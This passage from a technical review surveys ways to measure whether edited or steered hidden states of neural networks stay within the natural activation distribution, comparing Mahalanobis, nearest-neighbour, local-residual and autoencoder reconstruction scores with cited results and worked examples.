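Shrinkage helped a lot with small samples and made no difference once there were about twice as many states as dimensions. The diagonal version did nearly as well, but it would be a poor choice for many edits. In the two-feature example it gives both states a D of 2.12, because it ignores the correlation that makes one of them unusual. Shrinkage has a milder form of the same drawback. With α = 0.1, it changes one distance from 1.54 to 1.58 and the other from 6.71 to 4.87. In a direction with a thousandth of the average variance, the same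 α makes the assumed variance about a hundred times too large, so a departure in that direction looks about ten times shorter than it should.

Another solution is to measure D only within the leading principal components, which need fewer states to estimate. Vogels and colleagues do this to set the strength of steering. They find the components from prompts with and without the target behaviour, then measure D from the mean of the target class. As a function of the strength m, the squared distance of the steered state is a quadratic:

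D(h + m·v)² = a·m² + b·m + c

In this formula a is the squared length of the steering vector v after rescaling, c is the squared distance before steering, and b depends on the angle between v and the state's displacement from the class mean. Given a limit ε on the distance, the strongest permitted steering is

m = ( −b + √(b² − 4a(c − ε²)) ) / 2a

If the square root has no real value, the line misses the permitted region. The method then uses m = −b/2a, which brings the state as close as possible to the target class but leaves it outside the limit.

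The limit places no restriction on the part of v that lies outside the retained components. Vogels and colleagues argue that the components will preserve the separation between the two classes if the difference between them dominates the variation within each. For other edits, much of the movement may be in the discarded directions. The remedy is to add a residual term. If k components remain, the squared length of the part they miss is

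R² = ‖h − μ‖² − (y₁² + … + y_k²)

Dividing R² by the average variance of the discarded directions and adding the result to the truncated D² gives a single score, which again averages d over natural activations. Reporting D and R as separate percentiles is more informative, though, because it shows which kind of departure the edit caused.

Anthony and Kamnitsas fit a separate covariance for each class, but most of the detectors described here use one covariance for all classes. A shared covariance should be computed after subtracting each state's class mean. Otherwise, differences between classes count as natural variation, and a state that lies between two classes looks ordinary. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a sign that a shared covariance fits poorly. They set a cut-off to reject 5% of ordinary images from 1,000 classes, but the rejected images came from only 634 of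 those classes. If the natural states that exceed a cut-off come mostly from a few classes, those classes need their own covariance or cut-off.

### Why small eigenvalues dominate

Each principal component contributes 1 on average to D² for natural states, however little those states vary along it. The few components that hold most of the variance therefore contribute very little of the score. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) examined an image classifier in which 9 of the 512 components held about 70% of the variance. Those 9 components account for less than 2% of D² on natural states.

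Small eigenvalues are also the hardest to estimate. Limited samples tend to make them too small, which inflates D, so a high score may come from a few directions whose variance is underestimated. Either listing the largest terms yᵢ²/λᵢ or refitting Σ on another sample can reveal this.

The many small terms can also hide a large departure. Natural values of D² in 2,048 dimensions have a standard deviation of 64. An edit that moves a state by 5 standard deviations along one component adds about 25 to D², which takes a median state only to about the 65th percentile. Few natural states would be that extreme along a component chosen in advance, but the overall score barely registers it. A direct check of the edit direction v avoids this dilution:

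z = vᵀ(h′ − μ) / √(vᵀ Σ v)

This is the number of standard deviations between the edited state h′ and the mean along v. Because it covers only one dimension, a cut-off of 2 is reasonable. It is also much easier to estimate than D, because it needs only the variance of natural states along v rather than the full inverse of Σ. It does not replace D, since it can miss unusual combinations of values along v and other directions.

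### Origins in the detection of unusual inputs

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) made Mahalanobis distance a standard tool for neural networks. Its method was designed to detect inputs unlike an image classifier's training data, on which classifiers are often confidently wrong. The method computes a mean for each class and a covariance shared by all classes, then scores an image by its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean. Lee and colleagues justified this by noting that if each class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the class probabilities take the same form as those of a softmax classifier.

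In one test, the task was to detect pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The basic distance had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the network's confidence. Adding a small perturbation to each image and combining the distances from several layers raised the AUROC to 0.99.

Kamoi and Kobayashi showed that the score succeeded mainly because unfamiliar images vary more than ordinary ones in directions that matter little for classification, not for the reason Lee and colleagues had given. A single Gaussian fitted without class labels did equally well. Using only components 10 to 512, which hold little of the variance, gave the same AUROC of 0.94, while using only the first nine gave 0.88. But the first nine were enough to classify ordinary images with 94.1% accuracy, compared with 20.5% for the other 503. For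 edits, a high D can therefore come from directions that the rest of the network hardly uses.

The same low-variance components hindered detection in a harder test. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar images stood out only in the 120 components with the most variance, and including the remaining components obscured the difference. The two findings are compatible, because house numbers differ from photographs of objects in general appearance, whereas the two CIFAR sets look alike and differ mostly in which objects they show.

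Ren and colleagues proposed the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a background score:

relative score for class k = D_k² − D₀²

The relative score is D_k − D₀, where D_k is the distance from class k and D₀ is the distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. The subtraction cancels terms that are equally large in both distances. It raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on the CIFAR test and from 0.75 to 0.92 on chatbot requests with a pre-trained language model. After the models were fine-tuned on the task, the advantage often disappeared, and in one vision model the relative score was slightly worse (0.93 against 0.94).

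The subtraction is risky for edits because it can cancel a large unnatural shift. Suppose the classes do not differ along a direction that has a natural variance of 0.01 and is uncorrelated with the others. An edit that moves a state 1 unit from the mean in that direction adds 100 to both D_k² and D₀², so the relative score doesn't change. The relative distance can help show whether an edit has reached its target class rather than natural states in general, but not whether the edited state is natural, so researchers who use it should also report the ordinary D.

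The score also depends heavily on the layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained networks on chest X-rays without medical devices and tested whether D could pick out X-rays with pacemakers. In one network, the AUROC was 0.57 at the last hidden layer, the usual choice, and 0.75 at the best layer. The best layer was different when a network trained only on X-rays of men was given X-rays of women. They found the best layers using the unusual images, so a detector for unknown anomalies could not choose its layer this way. A researcher who edits a hidden state already knows the layer at which to measure D, but D may separate natural from unnatural states poorly at that layer.

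D is also less reliable when hidden states vary widely in length. Müller and Hein found that in many image classifiers this length varies far more than a Gaussian would predict, and that short states get a low D whether or not the image is unusual. Even plain black images can be accepted as ordinary. Their correction scales every state to length 1 before computing the mean, the covariance and the distance. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of ordinary images, this reduced the share of unusual images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, averaged over 44 models. It did not help models whose lengths already varied about as much as a Gaussian would predict, and in one of these the share rose from 25.7% to 28.3%.

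Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, make the correction adjustable by dividing each state by its length raised to a power β. Setting β to 0 leaves the state unchanged, and setting it to 1 gives the state length 1. They choose β using only ordinary data, which typically works better than any fixed rule. They also find that the reliability of D varies widely with a model's pre-training and fine-tuning, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. With full normalisation, the score no longer reflects any change an edit makes to a state's length. A steered state that is ten times too long but points in a natural direction will get an ordinary score, so the norm ratio still needs a separate check.

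### How scoring an edit differs

A high AUROC on unusual inputs doesn't establish that D ranks edits well. The hidden state of any image or prompt is reachable, no matter how strange the input, unlike the steered states that Mishra and colleagues studied. The earlier layers limit where unusual inputs can move a hidden state, but an edit can move it in any direction, including directions no input would. Tests on networks with planted hidden pathways, covered later, address more directly how well D ranks edits.

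Detectors also use the distance to the nearest class, because the class of an unusual input is unknown. An edit, however, has a target class. If the edit barely moves the state, the nearest class is still the original one, so the score is low even though the state has not reached the target class.

A person making an edit can choose one that gets a low score. Fort showed this with images. Tiny changes to the pixels of an unfamiliar image lowered its D² from about 2,800 to about 600, well within the ordinary range. With changes of at most 1/255 of the pixel range, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.41, which is worse than chance. The AUROC of the relative distance fell less, from 0.97 to 0.72. An optimiser that searches for an edit with a small D can exploit the same weakness without anyone intending it. Even the simple rule of Vogels and colleagues places each steered state exactly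 on the cut-off whenever it can reach it, so reporting afterwards that D is within the limit adds no evidence. If researchers used D to choose an edit, they need a different score to check the result.

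## Nearest-neighbour and local-geometry distances

The centre of a ring of natural states has a Mahalanobis distance of 0 even though no natural states lie near it, and nearest-neighbour distance detects this gap. Suppose 100 natural states lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, so each has a Mahalanobis distance of √2. The centre is 1 from its nearest natural state, whereas a new natural state on the circle is at most about 0.03 from one of the 100.

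### Concepts arranged in a ring

Some concepts have roughly this shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century in order around circles, and that Mistral 7B does the same with days and months.

However, the weekday circle seems to be mostly gaps. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found seven clusters in Llama-3.1-8B, one for each day, and no kind of input that filled the arcs between them. Adding a clock time to the prompt turned the state by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases about the weather did, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When a prompt expressed doubt between two days, the state usually stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre, with an even split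 reducing its distance from the centre by 21–27%. So a state halfway along the arc from Monday to Tuesday is unusual even though it lies on the ring, while one somewhat inside the ring may be ordinary.

A reference set of varied text may also partly fill the hole in the ring. In web text, states for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When Gupta and colleagues put each day into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven states, the scatter fell to 0.23. For an edit that changes the day, a useful additional comparison is with states from the same prompt naming each of the other days.

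Concepts that vary continuously may leave fewer gaps. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) treats temperature and hue in Llama-3.1-8B as continuous, but Gupta and colleagues did not test such concepts.

### Distance to the k-th neighbour

The simplest score that notices a hole is the distance from the edited state h′ to its k-th nearest reference state x₍ₖ₎:

d_k(h′) = ‖h′ − x₍ₖ₎‖

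With k = 1, a single stray reference state can make a strange edit look ordinary. A larger k requires several natural states nearby, but it also makes the score less local. In the ring example, once k exceeds a third of the reference set, the k-th neighbour of a natural state is more than 1 away, and the centre again looks more natural than the ring. Similarly, if a cluster has fewer than k members, its members have to find some of their neighbours elsewhere. k should therefore be smaller than the smallest group of natural states that matters for the edit. (A kernel density estimate, covered later, avoids a sharp cut-off at k by giving nearer states more weight.)

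Raw distance also ignores differences in density. If natural states are 0.1 apart in one cluster and 1 apart in another, an edit that lands 0.5 outside the tight cluster has a lower score than ordinary members of the loose one. The realism score corrects for this. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, designed it to judge single computer-generated images from a classifier's hidden states:

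R(h′) = the largest value, over reference states x, of ρ_k(x) / ‖h′ − x‖

Here ρ_k(x) is the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. If R is at least 1, h′ is at least as close to some reference state as that state's k-th neighbour is. 1/R grows as a state becomes less natural. On the ring with k = 3, 1/R is about 8 at the centre and at most 0.25 for a new natural state.

A reference state in a sparse region has a very large sphere, and any edit that lands inside it will pass. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore discard the half of the spheres with the largest radii. This makes the score more consistent but also makes natural states from sparse regions look unnatural, so held-out states need to be scored the same way. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 for sets of 50,000 images, and *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) still uses that value. A larger k covers more of the natural region but also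 more of the empty space around it.

In one experiment that resembles editing, they took pairs of an image generator's internal vectors that both produced realistic images, and scored the images generated along the straight line between them. Only 2.4% of the 500,000 lines had realism scores below 0.9 for more than a quarter of their images. Points between natural vectors can therefore be natural too, although this test scored the generated images rather than the vectors.

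### Distance from a local plane

A smooth manifold looks almost flat from close up, so another approach is to fit a plane to nearby natural states and measure how far the edited state is from it. Grant and colleagues define two such scores in an appendix. The first is the local principal-component residual:

1. For each reference state xᵢ, find its k nearest neighbours in the reference set.
2. Find the principal components of those neighbours, and keep the leading ones that together explain at least 95% of the local variance. Put these directions in the columns of a matrix Uᵢ.
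3. Remove the part of h′ − xᵢ that lies along these directions. The length of the rest is the residual, rᵢ = ‖(I − UᵢUᵢᵀ)(h′ − xᵢ)‖.
4. Report rᵢ for the reference state nearest to h′.

The paper's text describes step 4 this way, but its formula takes the smallest rᵢ over all reference states, which can give a very different answer. A state 10 units from the centre of the ring is 9 units from the nearest natural state, yet the formula scores it near zero. Every point outside a circle lies on two of its tangent lines, so the local line at some other reference state passes close to the distant state. Researchers should use the nearest reference state, as in the text's description.

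If t is the length of the part removed in step 3, the distance to the nearest reference state splits into two:

d₁² = r² + t²

The residual r ignores t, the movement within the local tangent plane. In the weekday example, if the neighbourhood includes both Monday and Tuesday, the fitted plane runs through the gap between them. A state in the middle of the gap then has a small residual, even though the state is about 0.45 ring radii from the nearest day's average, twice the scatter that remains within one context.

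Nearest-neighbour distance can miss small moves off the surface that natural states lie near. Suppose these states are about 1 unit apart along the surface and only 0.05 from it. An edit that moves a state 0.3 off the surface raises its nearest-neighbour distance from 1 to only about 1.04, but makes its residual, the distance from the surface, about six times as large as usual.

Grant and colleagues also describe a version that fits a single plane, centred on their mean, to the target-class states nearest to h′. This version takes less compute and returns the departure as a vector, which researchers can add to other states to test its effect. But it can fail when the target-class states form a ring and h′ is at the centre. If the data are slightly noisy, the states nearest to h′ come from all around the ring, so their mean is close to h′ and the residual is close to zero, even though h′ lies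 off the ring.

The second score is the local linear reconstruction error:

1. Find the k reference states nearest to h′.
2. Choose weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1 and bring w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k as close as possible to h′. A small penalty on large weights keeps the calculation stable.
3. Report the distance that remains.

The paper calls the weighted sum a convex combination, but that also requires non-negative weights. The score allows negative weights, so the sum can extrapolate far beyond the neighbours. Without the penalty, any three states on the ring can reconstruct every point in its plane. For example, three adjacent states reconstruct the centre with zero error, using weights of about 253, −506 and 253. If the weights had to be non-negative, the error would be about 1. Researchers who use this score should either forbid negative weights or report the largest weight alongside the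 error.

| Score | Centre of a ring | Gap between two clusters | Short step off a thinly sampled surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Misses it | Usually misses it | Detects it if the surface is flat |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour, raw or scaled | Detects it | Detects it if k is small enough | Barely changes |
| Local principal-component residual | Detects it | Misses it if the neighbourhood spans both clusters | Detects it |
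| Local linear reconstruction error | Misses it if the weights can be large and negative | Misses it if the neighbours come from both clusters | Detects it |

No single measure in the table detects all three, so a sensible minimum is one neighbour distance and one local residual. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses deviation from the local tangent space to compare straight and curved steering on synthetic data, and separately measures distance to the target class's centre.

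### Neighbourhood size and local dimension

Fitting a local plane requires more neighbours than the plane has dimensions, because k neighbours vary around their mean in at most k − 1 directions. If natural states vary locally in about 20 directions, a plane fitted to 10 neighbours leaves out at least 11 of them, and ordinary variation in those directions will look like a departure from the training distribution. But a large neighbourhood may include a bend in the manifold or states from another cluster.

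*How to track your tangent space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) tested local planes on a small network whose true geometry could be worked out. The network added numbers modulo 53 and rebuilt a list of eight numbers, using hidden states with 16 coordinates. Principal components of the nearest hidden states gave only a noisy estimate of the true plane, because neighbours from other pieces of the manifold distorted it. Another method recovered the true plane almost perfectly by fitting a plane to neighbouring token embeddings at the input, then using the network's derivatives to carry it forward to the chosen layer. However, this plane describes how a state would respond to small changes in the input, not which states occur, so it may miss shapes that appear only in the middle layers, such as the weekday circle.

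Mackey and colleagues consider direct fitting impractical in high dimensions because it needs too many reference states. The local residual is therefore a rough measure in a large language model. If held-out natural states have residuals about as large as those of the edited states, either the edit stayed near the surface or the planes fit too poorly to show whether it did. Adding a known off-surface shift to some natural states can help distinguish these cases, since their residuals should rise detectably if the measure is usable.

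The number of components to keep can come from the 95% rule or from an estimate of the intrinsic dimension. A common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances ρ₁ and ρ₂ from each of n states to its two nearest neighbours:

m̂ = n / Σ log(ρ₂/ρ₁)

If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, log(ρ₂/ρ₁) averages 1/m in m dimensions. The second neighbour is typically about 2.7 times as far away as the first along a curve, where m = 1, but only about 5% further in 20 dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* uses this relation to estimate dimension and finds that the dimension peaks in the middle layers of all six models it examines, so an estimate from one layer is a poor guide to the dimension at another.

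The estimate also depends on the scale. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) computes it at 12 neighbourhood sizes, each double the last. Even across several scales, the estimate may not reflect the manifold alone. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), near and far neighbour distances grow by similar amounts through the early layers of language models, which pushes their ratios towards 1 and raises the estimated dimension. Repeating the check with several dimensions is therefore safer, as it shows whether the edited state's percentile changes.

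### High dimensions and large reference sets

Distances become harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows. If two independent states each have m uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, their squared distance is a sum of m terms with mean 2 and variance 8. For large m, the distance is therefore close to √(2m), with a standard deviation of about 1. This standard deviation is 4% of the typical distance in 300 dimensions and 1% in 4,096. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between Gaussian points in 300 dimensions, most of them around 25 and none below 20. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports the same pattern for uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data.

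Nearest-neighbour distance, like Mahalanobis distance, can miss a large shift along one coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions, a shift of 10 standard deviations raises a state's typical distance from other states only from 90.5 to 91.1.

Distances bunch together less in real hidden states because the states occupy far fewer dimensions than the space around them. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) notes that commercial databases search high-dimensional embeddings efficiently, and investigates which properties make this possible. A quick test is to compare natural states' distance to their nearest neighbour with their distance to a random reference state. If the two are nearly equal, neighbour distances at that site contain little information. Bunching can also create hubs, a few reference states that are the nearest neighbours of many others without being close to them. If most of the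 edited states share the same few neighbours, their scores depend heavily on those neighbours.

A natural state's score also shrinks as the reference set grows. If n reference states fill an m-dimensional region evenly, the distance from a natural state to its k-th neighbour is roughly proportional to (k/n)^(1/m). Doubling n halves this distance on a ring, where m is 1. When m is 18, doubling n reduces it by only 4%, and halving it takes about 260,000 times as many states. An edited state's distance to the manifold does not shrink as n grows. For example, the centre of the ring stays 1 away from the nearest natural state however many states the ring contains. More data therefore make departures from the manifold easier to detect, but the improvement is very slow when m is large.

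This also makes it hard to compare raw distances from reference sets of different sizes. With m = 18, a class with 100 reference states has neighbour distances about 29% larger than an otherwise identical class with 10,000. Drawing the same number of reference states from each class removes this bias.

### Deep nearest-neighbour detection

Neighbour distance is an old tool for finding outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the hidden states of image classifiers because Mahalanobis detectors assume that each class is Gaussian, and a statistical test rejected that assumption for the networks studied. The detector scales the last hidden state to length 1 and measures the distance to its k-th neighbour among the training images. The cut-off is set to accept 95% of ordinary images, so no unusual images are needed to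 choose it.

With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector wrongly accepted 29% of unusual images on average, compared with 38% for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was better on house numbers (9% against 28%) but much worse on photographs of places (84% against 48%). On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 55% and Mahalanobis distance 87%.

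The best k was 1,000 with all the ImageNet training images and 10 with a random 1% of them, so the best ratio of k to the number of images stayed the same. Accuracy was also about the same. A check on edited hidden states can start from this ratio of about one in a thousand, but with a small reference set k may then be only 1 or 2, which lets outliers in the set affect the distance more.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses the same detector and sets the cut-off from the neighbour distances of the reference states. This removes the need for a separate calibration set, provided that the neighbour search for each state excludes that state and any others from the same prompt.

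Sun and colleagues needed to scale hidden states to length 1. Their ImageNet detector accepted about 99% of unusual images without scaling and 38% with it. Ordinary images had longer hidden states than unusual ones, and long vectors tend to be further apart. But *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that full scaling substantially harms several detectors on ImageNet-200, although it helps them on CIFAR-10. Partial scaling works better on ImageNet-200.

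The choice between raw, normalised and whitened coordinates depends on the edit:

- Raw coordinates preserve changes in length, but the directions with the most natural variance dominate the distance.
- Normalised coordinates hide changes in length, as they do with Mahalanobis distance. There is also less to gain from them where natural norms vary little, as at most of the last-token sites that Dalili and colleagues measured.
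- Whitened coordinates, the rescaled ones behind Mahalanobis distance, expose shifts in directions that hardly vary, but they also give noise as much weight as everything else and make distances bunch more.

As with Mahalanobis distance, a reasonable compromise is to use only the leading components and report the rest separately.

### The original state as a neighbour

Nearest-neighbour distances are biased towards making edited states look natural, because each edited state starts from a natural one. If the original state h is in the reference set, the distance from the edited state h′ to its nearest neighbour is at most the length of the edit. Suppose natural states are typically 10 units from their nearest neighbours and an edit moves h by 2. The edited state is then at most 2 units from its nearest neighbour, so it looks far more natural than a typical natural state, whatever the direction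 of the edit. The realism score has the same problem. *Rarity Score* (2022) notes that this score can be large simply because a sample is very close to one real example.

The reference set must therefore exclude the original state and its near-copies, such as states from paraphrases of the same prompt. For a patch, it should also exclude the state that supplied the new values, because a patched state that copies most of that state will lie close to it.

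Even then, a short edit cannot change the score much:

|d_k(h′) − d_k(h)| ≤ ‖h′ − h‖

In the same example, moving 2 units at right angles to the direction of the nearest neighbour raises the distance from 10 to about 10.2, so the score mostly reflects how isolated the original state was. Researchers should therefore also score the original state h against the same reference set and report the change, ideally divided by the length of the edit. A ratio near 1 means the edit moved the state almost directly away from the natural states, and a negative ratio means it moved the state closer to them.

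If the edit is meant to change the class, a reference set limited to the target class leaves out the original state automatically.

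## Reconstruction error from autoencoders

Neighbour distances and local planes need natural states close to every edited state. Reconstruction error avoids this by fitting one compressor to the whole reference set. An encoder e turns a hidden state into a shorter or sparser code, and a decoder f turns the code back into a hidden state. The score of an edited state h′ is the length of the part that the compressor fails to rebuild:

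r(h′) = ‖h′ − f(e(h′))‖

An autoencoder with a small code can only capture patterns that many natural states share, so it should reconstruct natural states well and unnatural ones badly. Tests on held-out natural states can confirm that it reconstructs natural states well. However, it often reconstructs unnatural states well too, because training never penalises it for doing so.

The raw error depends on the scale of the states, so researchers often divide it by the state's distance from the mean μ. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compute this fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) for single states:

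FVU(h′) = ‖h′ − f(e(h′))‖² / ‖h′ − μ‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a value of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean. An edit can lower the FVU without reducing the error, because it can move the state farther from the mean. Suppose a natural state is 10 units from the mean and has an error of 3, so its FVU is 0.09. An edit then moves it 20 units at right angles to its displacement from the mean, in a direction that the compressor captures fully. The error is still 3, but the squared distance from the mean has grown from 100 to 500, so the FVU falls to 0.018. Longer edits in the same direction would lower it further, making the state look more natural. Dividing the squared error by the reference states' average squared distance from the mean avoids this problem.

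The last step is to find the error's percentile among natural states held out from the compressor's training. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, do this for a detector that predicts an image classifier's mistakes. They found that the residual after compression is close to Gaussian in some classifiers and has much heavier tails in others, so a cut-off derived from a Gaussian would not transfer between models.

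### Principal components

The simplest compressor keeps the first K principal components of the reference set. If the columns of V are those components, the lost part is

(I − VVᵀ)(h′ − μ)

The length of the PCA reconstruction error is the residual R introduced earlier with the truncated Mahalanobis distance. Computing it requires no training beyond fitting the principal components, and it responds to any movement in the discarded directions.

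Reconstruction error does not detect movement in the directions the compressor keeps. If an edit moves a state from the mean to ten standard deviations along the first principal component, the reconstruction error is zero and the Mahalanobis distance is 10. In a real network, natural variation in the many other coordinates makes such an edit stand out less in the Mahalanobis distance, but the z-score along the edit direction is still 10. Similarly, if the activations form a ring and the compressor keeps the plane of the ring, the centre has zero error even though no activations lie there.

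The score detects less of a shift when K is larger. Shin and Kim keep 512 components, and one of their classifiers has 768-dimensional states, so a shift in a random direction would leave about a third of its squared length in the residual. But edits to a concept are seldom in random directions. Shin and Kim describe the leading components as the ones that separate the classes, and an edit meant to change the class moves the state mainly along those. The residual will then contain the edit's side effects but little of the intended change.

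Shin and Kim also use more than the length of the residual. They measure the distance from an image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among the residuals of the predicted class. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, adding this score to the classifier's confidence helped predict mistakes in every model. Pooling all the classes helped less, and made predictions worse in one model. These results support comparing an edited state with its target class, although the experiment covered only natural images.

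### Nonlinear autoencoders

An autoencoder with nonlinear layers can follow a curved manifold. If natural states form a ring, the decoder's outputs can lie along the ring, so a state at the centre gets a reconstruction error of about one radius. But this flexibility may help little in practice. Shin and Kim replaced principal components with an ordinary autoencoder and with a variational one, which adds noise to the code, and the results stayed within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

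The flexibility also creates new blind spots. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, start from the linear case. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum keeps the same subspace as principal components do, so it perfectly rebuilds points in that subspace at any distance from the data. They then show that nonlinear autoencoders fail in related ways:

- With ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, no unit switches on or off beyond some edge of the data. The autoencoder is linear there and may rebuild distant points along a whole ray.
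- Sigmoid units level off at extreme inputs, which limits this extrapolation. But where the units that serve two clusters overlap, the error can be low in the empty space between the clusters.

An autoencoder whose code is too large can also learn to copy any input. Even with a small code, an autoencoder can accurately rebuild inputs unlike its training data. Bouman and Heskes trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They found a code, well away from those of the training images, that decodes to a shape resembling none of the three digits. The autoencoder rebuilt this shape with an error of 0.014, while its lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, rebuilt a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error on any training image was 1.61.

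These failures depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and some appeared and disappeared between training epochs. A good result on one autoencoder is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with the same design. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for failures before relying on the score. If the code is small, one can decode a grid of codes and look for outputs that have a low error but lie far from the data. If the code is larger, an optimiser can search for such outputs.

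Nearest-neighbour distance in the original space is a better supplement to reconstruction error than a check on whether the code is ordinary, because it does not depend on the autoencoder. The code check would catch the first example but perhaps not the second, whose code lies on the border between the two classes, close to the codes of real images. An encoder also maps many states to the same code, so an ordinary code doesn't imply an ordinary state.

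### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much longer than the hidden state, but only a few of its entries, called features, are active at once. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

a = σ(W_enc(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec a + b

where a holds the feature activations, b and c are learned offsets, and σ sets most entries to zero. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is a decoder direction, the vector that one feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers have already trained SAEs for many open language models, so this is often the cheapest reconstruction score to obtain.

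It is poorly suited to one of the most common SAE-based edits, which adds a decoder direction dᵢ to the state with strength m. Suppose the encoder reads this change correctly, so that the activation of feature i rises by m and no other feature changes. The reconstruction then also moves by m·dᵢ, and the error stays exactly the same:

(h + m·dᵢ) − (ĥ + m·dᵢ) = h − ĥ

This holds however large m is. If the feature never exceeds 10 on natural text and the edit raises it to 100, the error doesn't change and the FVU usually falls. In real SAEs, decoder directions overlap, so a strong edit also changes the measured activations of other features, and in a TopK SAE the new feature can displace the weakest active one. The error may then rise, but as a side effect of the encoder's imperfections. A more direct check is to compare the activation of feature i with its natural range and see whether the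 features now active together ever occur together in natural states.

SAE error also gives false positives, because SAEs reconstruct some natural states much worse than others. Engels and colleagues found that in most of the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 SAEs they studied, a linear function of the hidden state predicted 70–95% of the variance in the squared length of the error. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did, and tokens early in a text are easier to reconstruct. A high error may therefore reflect the token or its position more than the edit. Reporting the change in error from the original state h removes much of this variation.

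A linear function also predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector itself, which suggests that SAEs largely miss some subspaces in which natural states vary. An edit within one of those subspaces would have a high SAE reconstruction error and so appear unnatural, although principal components might reconstruct it well.

The SAE should be given the edited hidden state h + m·v, not the steering vector v alone. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) points out that steering vectors are much shorter than hidden states and lack the components common to all of them, since subtracting one group of prompts from another cancels those components. The SAE's encoder has offsets that compensate for the common components, and when those components are missing, the offsets alone can switch features on. Lengthening the vector does not restore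 the missing components.

A low reconstruction error also does not show that the active features are meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. Three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one recovered three). The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in this simple setting but only 43% in a harder one, where training favoured the most frequent features. A natural hidden state with rare features may therefore have a high error too.

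### Reconstruction error and the network's output

A reconstruction is an edited state, so researchers can insert it into the network and measure how the output changes. In 2024 Wes Gurnee did this with SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Replacing states with their reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random changes of the same length did, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). Gurnee called the errors pathological because they seemed to fall in directions to which the network was unusually sensitive.

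Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but argued that the comparison was unfair. Natural states vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas a uniformly random change spreads its length over all directions, including many that hardly matter to the network. So they tested two more realistic changes, one along the difference between two natural states and the other along the difference between two random draws from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as natural states. Both generally had effects much closer to those of SAE errors, and at layer 6 the effect of the Gaussian version was nearly the same.

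Engels and colleagues later overstated this reply slightly by summarising it as showing that the effect disappears. Lee and Heimersheim still found considerable differences between layers and could not explain them. But the original ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 are no longer good evidence that SAE errors are special.

The dispute also affects the choice of a random control for any edit. An earlier baseline moved each state towards another natural state, which also removes part of the original state. Lee and Heimersheim found that this removal made the effect larger. A control direction should therefore have the same covariance as natural states and be independent of the state it changes.

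Engels and colleagues tested whether the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error affect the network differently by adding each part back to the reconstruction in turn and measuring how much of the lost prediction accuracy returned. Each part restored accuracy roughly in proportion to its size. Unlike the predictable part, the unpredictable part stays about the same size in the middle layers as SAEs grow wider with a fixed number of active features. If this trend continues, wider SAEs alone will not bring the error to zero, so an edited state's error will always have to exceed the error of natural states to stand out.

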